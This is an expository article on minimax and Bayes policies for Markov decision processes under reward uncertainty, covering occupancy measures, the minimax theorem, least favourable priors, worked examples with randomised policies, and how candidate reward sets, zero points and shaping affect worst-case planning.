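# Minimax policies under reward uncertainty and the least favourable prior

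## Choosing one policy for several candidate reward functions

Planning under reward uncertainty means choosing how an agent should act without knowing exactly which reward function it should maximise. The planner knows only a candidate set, meaning a set of reward functions any of which may be the true one, and must choose a single policy. One method is to put probabilities on the candidates (a prior) and pick the policy with the best average result. The other is to pick a minimax policy, which is a policy whose worst result over the candidates is least bad. These methods usually lead to different behaviour, but a minimax policy also has the best average result under the least favourable prior, which is the prior for which the best achievable average result is as low as possible.

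### Policies, return and the occupancy measure

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The next state is drawn from fixed transition probabilities, and the reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to the state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sorts policies by what they may depend on. The most general kind can use the whole history of states and actions, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. A deterministic policy never randomises. Histories in this setting exclude rewards, so the agent cannot infer the true reward function from the rewards it receives.

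The return of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards:

J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so rewards count for less the later they arrive.

With many candidate rewards it would be tedious to recompute this expectation for each one. The occupancy measure makes that unnecessary. For every pair of state and action it adds up, with discounting, the probability that the agent is in that state taking that action:

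μ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Exchanging the order of the two sums in the return (first over time, then over state-action pairs) gives

J(π, r) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) = ⟨μ_π, r⟩,

which is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. Suppose γ = 0.9, so that the entries of any occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and suppose a delivery robot's policy puts 4 of those 10 units in a corridor and 6 in a loading bay. If the corridor pays 1 per step and the bay pays 3, the return is 4 + 18 = 22. If another candidate reward pays 2 and 0, the return is 8. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases and only the prices have changed.

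Return is therefore linear in the reward for a fixed policy, and linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed reward. Most of the theory relies on this linearity. Grand-Clément contrasts this case with uncertainty about transition probabilities, where return is generally not linear in the unknown quantity and the planner needs stronger assumptions to make the problem tractable.

A non-negative function μ(s, a) is an occupancy measure if and only if it obeys a conservation law: for each state, the discounted time spent there equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. These constraints are linear and finite in number, so the occupancy measures form a convex polytope. Each corner of the polytope is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. Any point μ in the polytope is produced by a stationary policy that takes each action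 in proportion to its share of the time spent in the state: π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

Under a mixed policy, the agent draws one of several deterministic policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. The mixed policy's occupancy measure is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of drawing each, and its return under every reward is the average of their returns with the same weights. Since the polytope contains the averaged occupancy measure, some stationary policy that randomises state by state also has that measure. The two policies therefore have the same return under every candidate reward, and the planner can use either. Both can be awkward in practice. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare, where a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator helped to pick the treatment.

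### Where the candidate rewards come from

Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people struggle to put numbers on the strength of their preferences, and an MDP needs such a number for every state and action. People may also confuse a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states. Regan and Boutilier therefore let the user give only bounds on the rewards, and narrow them with yes-or-no questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?". Each answer rules out some of the candidate reward functions, and planning can begin long before only one remains.

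The true reward may also be uncertain even when the designer has written down a definite reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the agent's trajectory. It takes the designer's weights as evidence about the true weights, given the environment for which the designer chose them. For example, if that environment had no icy roads, the designer's weight on ice tells us very little about the true weight. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and the method combines them into one probability distribution over the true reward.

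Expert behaviour is another source of candidate rewards, but it is ambiguous. If an expert with occupancy measure μ_E acts optimally, the true reward r must satisfy ⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩ ≥ 0 for every possible occupancy measure μ. Sums and positive multiples of rewards that satisfy this condition also satisfy it, so demonstrations alone leave a cone of candidates. The cone includes the zero reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. Comparisons are a related kind of data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's true reward as a random variable and considers an agent that infers a proxy from a data set of choices between pairs of partial trajectories.

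Sometimes there is no single true reward, because the agent will serve different people. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, give the example of a vehicle whose passengers rank speed, safety and comfort differently, though the physics of driving is the same for all of them.

Methods that infer a distribution over reward functions provide both the candidates and a prior over them. Bounds from an expert, or optimality constraints from a demonstration, provide only the set of candidates, so any prior must come from elsewhere.

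### Average-case and worst-case criteria

A small example will serve throughout. The agent acts once and has three options, and there are two candidate rewards, r1 and r2.

| Option | Return under r1 | Return under r2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

With only one decision, a policy's occupancy measure is the list of probabilities with which it picks A, B and C. If these probabilities are a, b and c, the policy's return is 10a + 5c under r1 and 8b + 5c under r2.

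In general, let the candidates be r1, …, rn. A prior p assigns them probabilities p1, …, pn that add up to 1. A Bayes policy maximises expected return under the prior:

max over π of Σ pᵢ J(π, rᵢ)

By linearity this sum equals J(π, r̄), where r̄ = Σ pᵢ rᵢ is the mean of the candidate rewards for each state and action. Finding a Bayes policy is therefore ordinary planning with one reward function, and Eysenbach and colleagues train theirs with standard reinforcement learning on the mean reward. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so a planner who trusts the prior never needs to randomise. However, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* points out that planning with the mean "disregards reward uncertainty while planning". Two priors with the same mean reward lead to the same behaviour, however widely the candidates behind them disagree.

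A maximin policy ignores the prior and maximises the lowest return over the candidate set:

max over π of minᵢ J(π, rᵢ)

The other worst-case criterion measures each policy against what was achievable. Write V*(r) for the optimal value function, the highest return that any policy can earn under r. The regret of π under r is the shortfall V*(r) − J(π, r). In the table, option C has a regret of 5 under r1, because A would have earned 10. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret as small as possible:

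min over π of maxᵢ [ V*(rᵢ) − J(π, rᵢ) ]

If a policy's largest regret is δ, then no other policy would outperform it by more than δ, whatever the true reward is. Regan and Boutilier consider this guarantee an advantage over Bayesian methods, which provide none for individual cases.

For a planner with a fixed prior, maximising expected return is equivalent to minimising expected regret. As Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, expected regret is the expected value of V*(r), which the planner's choice cannot affect, minus expected return. This argument fails in the worst case because the adverse reward may change from policy to policy, and V*(r) changes with it. Eysenbach and colleagues use "minimax policy" for the policy that maximises worst-case return. Here it means any policy that is optimal in the worst case, by return or by regret.

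The set of policies the planner may choose from also matters. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define minimax regret as above for a finite set of MDPs, which may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards, but they allow only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. They exclude randomisation mainly to make exact search possible, and they concede that randomised policies may do better on some problems. They exclude memory because their method limits how many policies a planner may prepare. A policy with memory could use the observed transitions to infer which MDP it was in and act differently in each, which would make it equivalent to several policies.

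### Origins

Most of this vocabulary comes from statistics. In 1939 Abraham Wald proposed the minimax principle for cases in which the statistician sets aside any prior. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald then took the idea that a statistical decision is a kind of game from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. He worked out the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In a 1951 review of that book, Leonard Savage introduced the comparison with the best action for the same state of the world. Savage called the difference "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which seems to have come from John Milnor, according to *Online Learning* (2019). Planning with imprecise MDPs became an active field in the mid-2000s, at first mostly with uncertain transitions and the maximin criterion. Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to uncertain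 rewards. Exact methods are still improving, and the search algorithm of Lutz and colleagues proves its single policies optimal substantially more often than earlier methods do.

### The game between planner and adversary

Wald's game carries over directly to rewards. The planner picks a policy and an adversary picks a reward from the candidate set, and neither sees the other's choice. The planner then receives J(π, r) and the adversary receives −J(π, r), so the game is zero-sum. For the regret criterion, the adversary's payoff is V*(r) − J(π, r) instead.

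The adversary picks one reward function for the whole run. Regan and Boutilier note that an adversary who could switch rewards at every step would be too strong, because the uncertainty is about a single fixed reward function. The minimax approach does not require believing that the adversary exists. Wald, who treated Nature as the adversary, admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did when its choice is unknown.

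One can write the game as a matrix with a row for each deterministic stationary policy, a column for each candidate reward, and the return in each cell. The table of A, B and C is such a matrix. For larger problems the matrix is far too big to write out (ten states with four actions each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rows), but it is finite, which is enough for the theory to apply.

Suppose first that lotteries are forbidden. If the planner commits first and the adversary replies, the planner can secure the max-min of the matrix. If the adversary commits first, the planner gets the min-max. Replying is never worse than committing, so max-min ≤ min-max. The gap can be large, as in Grand-Clément's example with one state and two actions. One candidate reward function assigns 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, and the other does the reverse. Over a single step, a planner who commits to either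 action can secure only 0, while a planner who replies to a known reward gets 1.

The gap closes when both sides can randomize. The planner can toss a coin between the two actions and secure an expected ½ against either reward. The adversary can toss a coin between the two rewards, and then no action earns more than ½ on average. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the largest minimum expected gain of one player equals the smallest maximum expected loss of the other, and each player has a mixed strategy that attains it (Theorem of the Day, *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*). This shared amount is called the value of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that the players can guarantee it even if each knows the other's strategy, so a planner loses nothing by announcing a maximin lottery in advance.

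For uncertain rewards the theorem has a particular reading, because a lottery over candidate rewards is a prior, and by linearity the planner faces its mean reward. So

max over mixed π of minᵢ J(π, rᵢ) = min over p of V*(r̄),

where r̄ is the mean reward under p. The left side is the worst-case problem. The right side contains only average-case problems, one for each prior, and the prior that attains the minimum is the least favourable prior. A policy and a prior that are each a best reply to the other form a saddle point. The same holds for regret, with regrets in the cells of the matrix: Lim and Park observe that the two games differ only by a term that depends on the state of the world and not on the decision. The candidate set need not be finite either. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding equality for return over any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, and in that case the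 adversary needs no lottery, since every average of candidates is itself a candidate.

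## Why the worst-case policy differs from the average-case policy

A Bayes planner judges a policy by its average return under the candidate rewards, while a maximin planner judges it by its smallest return. The average is linear in the occupancy measure, but the minimum is only concave. The two planners therefore usually choose different policies, and only the maximin planner may need to randomise.

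### Averaging keeps only the mean reward

A Bayes policy is simply an optimal policy for the mean reward r̄, because for any occupancy measure μ

Σᵢ pᵢ ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ = ⟨μ, Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ⟩ = ⟨μ, r̄⟩.

The same μ appears in every term because the agent does not observe its rewards. If it did, μ might differ from candidate to candidate, and the equation would fail.

A Bayes planner gains nothing from a lottery over policies. The lottery's expected return is a weighted average of the policies' expected returns, so at least one policy does as well as the lottery.

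In the running example, let r1 have probability 0.6. The mean reward is 6 for A, 3.2 for B and 5 for C, so the Bayes policy is A. The spread of the candidate rewards around this mean does not affect the choice. If A's reward were 100 under r1 and −135 under r2, its mean would still be 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 135 = 6, and A would still be the Bayes policy.

Even after inferring a distribution over rewards, an agent can choose different policies depending on whether it plans for the mean or the worst case. In *Inverse Reward Design*, a robot encounters lava that was absent from the designer's training map, so the designer's reward function leaves the value of crossing it uncertain. Suppose the direct route over the lava is worth 10 plus an unknown amount that is equally likely to be +20 or −20, and a detour is worth 8. An agent that plans with the mean reward crosses the lava, because 10 exceeds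 8, while an agent that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because crossing could be worth −10. The robots in the paper plan for the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions, and they avoided lava better than robots that optimised the designer's reward literally. The experiment did not include a robot that planned with the mean of the inferred distribution, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from worst-case planning and how much from inferring the distribution. Worst-case planning will also make such a robot avoid unfamiliar good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as the paper acknowledges.

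Eysenbach and colleagues compared training a Bayes policy on the mean reward with training it on a new reward function drawn from the prior for each episode. The equation above shows that both methods have the same objective. When a simulated point had to cross a plane with penalty zones in unknown places, both reached the highest possible return. Training on the mean was slightly faster, probably because its rewards were less noisy.

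The reduction fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because return is not linear in them. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) gives the example of a gambler who pays 1 for each round spent in a casino and can play or leave. Winning brings a payout and ends the game, losing keeps the gambler in the casino, and the probability of losing is unknown. Averaged over that probability, never playing is worth 1 and always playing is worth −45.55, because a gambler with bad odds hardly ever gets out. The best policy of the kind considered plays with a fixed probability each round and is worth about 1.34, so even a Bayes planner gains from randomising here.

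### The minimum is concave

For a candidate set r1, …, rn, write

g(μ) = minᵢ ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩

for the worst-case return of a policy with occupancy measure μ. Take a second policy with occupancy measure μ′, and a lottery that picks the first policy with probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ. For every candidate rᵢ,

⟨λμ + (1 − λ)μ′, rᵢ⟩ = λ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ + (1 − λ)⟨μ′, rᵢ⟩ ≥ λ g(μ) + (1 − λ) g(μ′).

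The inequality holds for every candidate, including the one that is worst for the lottery, so g(λμ + (1 − λ)μ′) ≥ λ g(μ) + (1 − λ) g(μ′). This means that g is concave. If 0 < λ < 1 and no single candidate is worst for both policies, the lottery's worst case is strictly better than the weighted average of the two policies' worst cases, and it may be better than either of them.

Suppose the running example had only options A and B. Each has a worst-case return of 0. A lottery that picks A with probability a has an expected return of 10a under r1 and 8(1 − a) under r2. At a = 4/9, both are 40/9, or about 4.44. The lottery has a better worst case than either option because neither reward function gives both options a return of 0.

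Grand-Clément's example with one state and two actions shows the shape of g when the agent faces the same choice at every step. Each of the two candidate rewards pays 1 for a different action and 0 for the other. If the agent takes the first action with probability x each time, the worst-case return is

min(x, 1 − x) / (1 − γ).

The worst-case return rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to a peak at x = ½, then falls linearly to 0 at x = 1. With γ = 0.9, the peak is 5. Under a prior that assigns probability p to the first reward, the expected return is [px + (1 − p)(1 − x)] / (1 − γ), which is linear in x. The Bayes planner therefore chooses x = 1 if p > ½ and x = 0 if p < ½, and is indifferent between all values of x if p = ½. The maximin planner chooses x = ½.

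An agent with a clock can get much of the same protection without a lottery. If it alternates between the two actions and γ = 0.9, it earns 5.26 under one reward and 4.74 under the other. Whenever γ is at least ½, some less regular fixed sequence splits the total exactly in half. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that serve several users at once. They use a concave criterion that gives the most weight to the worst-off user, and show that randomised policies and policies that depend on the past can both improve on deterministic stationary ones. Their history-dependent policies track each user's accrued reward, which is more information than a clock gives. An agent that acts only once, as in the running example, cannot spread its choices over time, so it can get this protection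 only by randomising.

g is concave in the occupancy measure but need not be concave in the action probabilities. In a problem with several states, the return can contain the probability of an action in one state multiplied by the probability of an action in the next. Grand-Clément shows that, because of such products, the return need not be concave in the action probabilities even when the reward is known. The inequality above applies to drawing one of two policies at the start, which generally differs from averaging their action probabilities in each state.

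### The running example as a picture

Each option is a point on a graph, with its return under r1 on the horizontal axis and its return under r2 on the vertical axis. A is at (10, 0), B at (0, 8) and C at (5, 5). A lottery between two options lies on the segment that joins them, and lotteries over all three fill the triangle. This triangle is the convex hull of the three points and contains every pair of returns the planner can achieve.

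Policies with the same expected return lie on a straight line. If r1 has probability 0.6, the lines are 0.6x + 0.4y = k, with slope −1.5. As k increases, the line moves up and to the right, and the last point of the triangle it touches is the Bayes policy, which here is A, at k = 6. With a different slope, the last point might be B or C. A line parallel to an edge would touch that whole edge last, and any lottery between the two options at the ends of the edge would then have the same expected return as either option.

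Policies with the same worst-case return lie instead on an L-shaped curve whose corner is on the diagonal x = y. The planner moves the corner as far up the diagonal as possible while the curve still touches the triangle. The last point of contact is C, where the corner is at (5, 5). On the edge from C to A, x + y = 10, so every point other than C has y below 5. On the edge from C to B, every point other than C has x below 5. Option C is therefore the only maximin policy, and no lottery matches its worst-case return.

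| Policy | Expected return, r1 at 0.6 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3.2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 4.44 | 4.44 |

Choosing C over A costs 1 in expected return and raises the lowest return from 0 to 5.

Whether the maximin policy needs a lottery depends on how good the safe option is. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses several objectives in place of several candidate rewards, but the mathematics is the same. In one example, three actions pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. Choosing between the first two with a fair coin earns an average of 1.5 per step on each objective, so the maximin policy never uses the third, which lies below the segment between the other two points. In the running example, C lies above the segment from A to B, which crosses the diagonal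 at 4.44. If C paid only 4 under both rewards, the maximin planner would drop it and randomise between A and B.

Park and colleagues place the max-min solution on the diagonal, where all objectives have equal returns. This is right when the diagonal crosses the part of the boundary where one return can rise only if the other falls, but it can fail otherwise. If the only options gave returns of (3, 10) and (2, 1) under r1 and r2, the planner would choose the first. Its return would be far higher under r2 than under r1, but giving up the surplus would not raise the return under r1.

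Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University use the same picture, with losses instead of returns, for a commuter who must decide how to travel before knowing the weather. The Bayes choice is the bike when sun is very likely, the car when rain is very likely, and the bus in between. In the minimax solution, the commuter chooses at random with a weight of 3/5, which keeps the expected loss at or below 3.8 whatever the weather.

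### What a lottery guarantees

The lottery between A and B guarantees 4.44 only if the adversary cannot see which policy is drawn. An adversary who saw the draw would answer A with r2 and B with r1, and the planner would always get 0. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) gives the general inequality for losses, which is that the largest expected loss is never more than the expectation of the largest loss and can be much less. In *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014), the adversary knows the planner's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. This assumption is reasonable for reward uncertainty because the true reward function does not depend on the outcome of the agent's draw.

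Economists have argued about whether such hedging is real. In 1961, Howard Raiffa argued that if a coin toss can hedge against the unknown, there is little to justify ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that it depends on when the coin is tossed. A toss after the state of the world is settled does hedge, but a toss before then hedges only in advance, because once the coin lands the person is left with an unhedged choice. An agent with a fixed but unknown reward function normally randomizes after the state is settled, so its randomization does hedge.

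The guarantee still covers only the expected reward. If r1 is true, the lottery between A and B pays 10 with probability 4/9 and nothing with probability 5/9. A planner who will act only once and cares about the amount actually received might reasonably prefer a certain 4, although the maximin criterion ranks the lottery higher.

Lotteries can also help under criteria other than the minimum. According to *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty*, for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which a random decision strictly beats every deterministic one. When the probabilities are known, deterministic decisions are enough if the risk measure and the set of feasible decisions are both convex. Some common measures, such as those that combine the mean with a penalty for deviations from it, can favour randomising even when the probabilities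 are known.

### Worst-case plans depend on where the agent starts

A Bayes planner can work out the best action in each state from the mean reward there and the value of the states that may follow. Grand-Clément shows for MDPs with known rewards that one deterministic policy is then optimal from every starting state. A maximin planner may have no single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

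Grand-Clément's counterexample has two states, s₀ and s₁, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first reward counts. The rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In s₀ the first action gives a reward of 1 − t and the second gives −1, so the agent always takes the first. In s₁ the first action gives 0 and the second gives 2t − 1. An agent that is certain to start in s₁ should take the first action, because the second could give −1.

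Now suppose the agent starts in either state with probability ½. If it still takes the first action in s₁, its return is ½(1 − t), which is 0 in the worst case. If it tosses a fair coin in s₁, its return is

½(1 − t) + ½ · ½(2t − 1) = ¼

for every value of t. The second action in s₁ pays best when s₀ pays worst, so it works as insurance for a start in s₀. The right behaviour in s₁ thus depends on what might have happened in a state that the agent did not visit. *Inverse Reward Design* runs into a related difficulty: when the planner takes the worst case over a whole trajectory, the problem is no longer equivalent to an ordinary MDP, because the objective may not split into a separate reward for each state.

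### A bandit with 21 arms

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the two criteria with a bandit problem in which the agent chooses once among 21 arms, numbered here from 0 to 20. The true goal is either arm 0 or one of arms 11 to 20, and the prior is uniform over these eleven possible goals. Each possible goal defines a candidate reward function, equal to minus the squared distance between the chosen arm and that goal.

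The average goal is 155/11, or about 14.1. For any arm s, the average loss works out as

(s − 14.1)² + 27.4,

where 27.4 is the variance of the goals. This is the spread of the candidates, and it appears as a constant that no choice of arm can change. The Bayes planner just picks the arm closest to the average goal, which is arm 14. The goal at 0 is one of eleven, so it pulls the choice only slightly to the left.

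The worst case for any arm is either goal 0 or goal 20, so only these two goals matter to the maximin planner. The larger of s² and (20 − s)² is smallest at s = 10, regardless of how many goals lie between the extremes or how likely each one is.

| Arm | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (Bayes) | 27.4 | 196 |
| 10 (maximin) | 44.1 | 100 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 256 |
| 11 | 36.9 | 121 |

The last two rows are included because Eysenbach and colleagues give arm 16 as the Bayes choice and arm 11 as the minimax choice. For the rewards they define, the correct choices are arms 14 and 10, numbered from 0. Numbering from 1 makes these 15 and 11, which explains the printed 11 but not the 16. Numbering from 1 and using plain distance instead of squared distance gives both printed numbers, since the Bayes choice is then the median goal, which is 15 when numbered from 0 and so the sixteenth arm.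 The error may have arisen this way, but the paper defines the reward with squared distance. The Bayes and minimax choices still differ after the correction.

Lotteries do not help in this problem. If a lottery over arms has mean m and variance v, its expected loss for a goal g is (g − m)² + v, which is v more than the loss of an arm at m. Against the worse of the two extreme goals, any lottery has an expected loss of at least 100. Arm 10 is a good compromise between the extremes, as C is in the running example. If only arms 0 and 20 were available, either one would have a largest loss of 400, and choosing between them by a coin toss would halve the largest expected loss.

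### When the two criteria agree

If one policy is optimal under every candidate reward, it is a Bayes policy under any prior, and no other policy has a better worst case. The worst-case and average-case criteria can conflict only when no such policy exists.

The criteria can also agree when the planner knows only a lower and an upper bound for each reward r(s, a) and the rewards can vary independently within their bounds. Occupancy measures are never negative, so the worst case for every policy is the reward function that sets every entry to its lower bound. The maximin planner can solve an ordinary MDP with these lower bounds and needs no lottery. A Bayes planner whose mean reward is the midpoint of each interval solves an MDP with the midpoints. If all the intervals have the same width, the two reward functions differ by a constant. This changes the return of every policy by the same amount,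 so the same policies are optimal for both. If the widths differ, the maximin planner is more averse than the Bayes planner to state-action pairs with wide reward intervals.

A more general test uses the Bayes policy itself. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove, in terms of losses, that a Bayes rule is minimax if its loss in every state of the world is at most its average loss under the prior. For returns, the condition is that the Bayes policy π never earns less than its own average:

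J(π, rᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ pⱼ J(π, rⱼ) for every i.

This condition is enough because no other policy π′ can then have a better worst case than π. The lowest return of π′ is at most its average under the prior, which is at most the average of π because π is a Bayes policy. By the condition, the average of π is at most the lowest return of π. Notes from Lund University single out the case in which the Bayes rule does equally well in every state of the world, where the condition holds automatically.

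Option C is of this kind. If r1 has probability 0.45, A is worth 4.5 on average, B 4.4 and C 5, so C is both the Bayes policy and the maximin policy. The same is true for any probability of r1 between 3/8 and ½, and these are the least favourable priors in the example. At 0.6, the planner is confident enough in r1 to accept the risk of A, so A is the Bayes policy while C is still the maximin policy.

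The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the bandit, a prior that gives goal 0 a probability of 1/3 and goal 15 a probability of 2/3 has an average goal of 10, which happens to be the midpoint of the extreme goals, so both criteria select arm 10. Yet the condition fails, because the average loss under this prior is 50 and the largest loss is 100.

A policy that ties for the best average can also do badly in the worst case. In the example of Park and colleagues, equal weights on the two objectives make the first action, the second action and every lottery between them equally good on average. All of these are Bayes policies, but only the 50-50 lottery is maximin. A planner who always took the first action would get no reward on the second objective.

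## Choosing the candidate rewards, their zero points and the measure of loss

A candidate reward with a tiny probability hardly affects a Bayes planner's choice of policy, but it can determine a minimax planner's. The minimax solution therefore depends heavily on which rewards the planner includes, where it sets the zero point of each, and what units it uses for each.

### The shape of the candidate set

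The simplest candidate set is a finite list, such as r1 and r2. Adding averages of the listed rewards doesn't change a policy's worst-case return or regret, so only the corners of the set need to be checked. A policy's return under an average is at least its lowest return on the list, and its regret is at most its largest regret on the list because regret is convex in the reward.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of k known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This set of rewards has only k corners, each of which puts all the weight on one feature, so the worst case for a policy is the feature on which it scores lowest. Regan and Boutilier allow any polytope of rewards, meaning any bounded set defined by a list of linear inequalities.

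If the planner has an independent interval for the reward of each state and action, the set of candidate rewards is a box. In Regan and Boutilier's random test problems, which have ten states and five actions, the box has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Only the corner with every entry at its lower bound matters for worst-case return, so the maximin policy is the optimal policy for that reward.

Using a box discards what the planner knows about how rewards vary together. With only options A and B and the list r1, r2, a lottery can guarantee an expected reward of 4.44. The separate intervals are 0 to 10 for A and 0 to 8 for B, so the box includes a reward under which both options yield 0, and no lottery can guarantee more than 0.

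Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that planners assume independence between states only because it makes computation easier. The standard robust method finds the worst reward separately for each state. If the true candidate set couples the rewards of different states, this method instead optimises against the smallest set that contains the true one and lets rewards vary independently across states. That set can be much larger.

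Gadot and colleagues instead use a ball, the set of all rewards within a distance α of a nominal reward r₀. The lowest return of a policy with occupancy measure μ is then

⟨μ, r₀⟩ − α‖μ‖_q,

where the norm q depends on how the planner measures distance. If distance means the largest change in any single entry, the ball is a box with equal sides, q is 1, and the penalty is α/(1 − γ) for every policy. With ordinary Euclidean distance, q is 2 and the penalty is larger for policies that concentrate on a few state-action pairs. Take one state and two actions that nominally pay 1 per step, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Always taking the first action gives μ = (10, 0) and a lowest return of 10 − 10 = 0. Taking each action half the time gives μ = (5, 5) and a lowest return of 10 − 7.07 = 2.93.

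A box can still be the safer choice if the candidates are only a sample. The robots in *Inverse Reward Design* did better when they took the minimum over sampled rewards separately at each time step. This was probably because a single minimum for the whole trajectory works only if one sampled reward happens to be pessimistic about every type of terrain.

Human feedback can also define the set of candidate rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) turns each piece of feedback into a constraint. If an expert's policy π_E is within t of optimal, the true reward r satisfies J(π_E, r) ≥ V*(r) − t. If someone judges one trajectory no better than another, the first trajectory's return under the true reward is no higher than the second's. The candidate set contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints, so adding feedback never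 enlarges the set or raises the lowest achievable worst-case loss.

Such a set also needs a bound on the size of the rewards. Optimal demonstrations leave a cone of candidates, so 1,000r is a candidate whenever r is, and every regret under it is 1,000 times as large. When the agent has to act in a new environment, there may be no policy that is optimal under every candidate. Every policy then has infinite worst-case regret, so the criterion cannot be used to choose between them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) construct such a case in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. The obvious fix is to keep only rewards with entries between −1 and 1, but they object that it is unclear what bias this box introduces. A uniform prior over the box also favours some policies over others. In their two-state example with four deterministic policies, one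 policy is optimal for only 1/6 of the box when the discount factor is close to 1, rather than the 1/4 it would have under an equal split.

### Trivial and extreme candidates

A single uninformative candidate reward can stop the maximin criterion from distinguishing between policies. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an unrestricted adversary could make all rewards zero. Suppose the running example had a third candidate that gave every option a reward of 0. Every policy would then have a lowest return of 0, and the maximin planner would have no reason to prefer C to A or B. Kleine Buening and colleagues use regret instead for this reason. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so none has any regret under it and the candidate does not affect the choice of policy.

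Regret gives less protection against an extreme candidate. Suppose the third reward gave 5 for A and B but −100 for C. The maximin planner, who previously always chose C, would now choose it with a probability of about 0.5% and otherwise randomise between A and B. C has a regret of 105 under the new candidate, so the minimax-regret planner would also rarely choose it, with a probability of about 4%. A Bayes planner who gave r1 a probability of 0.45 and the new candidate 0.001 would still choose C, because its average return would be about 4.9, compared with 4.5 for A. A minimax planner cannot include a candidate but give it little weight.

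### The zero point of each candidate

Adding a constant to a single known reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which policies are optimal, as Grand-Clément notes. The reward's zero point and units therefore matter little until a planner compares returns across candidate rewards.

Suppose we add 3 to the reward for every option under r2, so that A yields 3, B yields 11 and C yields 8. Under r1 they still yield 10, 0 and 5. Choosing A with probability a and C otherwise gives an expected reward of 5 + 5a under r1 and 8 − 5a under r2. These are equal at a = 0.3, so the maximin policy is now 30% A and 70% C, which guarantees an expected reward of 6.5. If we add k instead of 3, with k between 0 and 10, the maximin policy chooses A with probability k/10. At k = 10 the planner always chooses A, although the differences between the options under each reward function are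 unchanged.

The constant doesn't change the Bayes planner's choice, because at any prior it raises every option's average return by the same amount. It doesn't change regret either, because V*(r2) rises by 3 along with each option's return.

Designers can shift a reward without noticing. To speed up learning, they often add a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is a number that they assign to each state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) discusses when terms of this form leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. In a discounted MDP with a bounded potential, the terms along a trajectory cancel:

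[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

From a fixed start state, shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. If the designer shapes only r2, with a potential of −3 at the start, the returns under r2 shift exactly as in the example. The shaping is harmless for an agent that knows its reward is r2, but it changes the maximin policy of an agent that is unsure whether its reward is r1 or r2.

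More data may not settle the zero point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with positive probability reveals the reward only up to changes that preserve the optimal policies. Preference comparisons also leave the zero point undetermined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) considers reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score responses to a prompt. The usual training objective depends only on differences between scores, so each model can add its own arbitrary constant for each prompt, which makes the minimum over several models meaningless.

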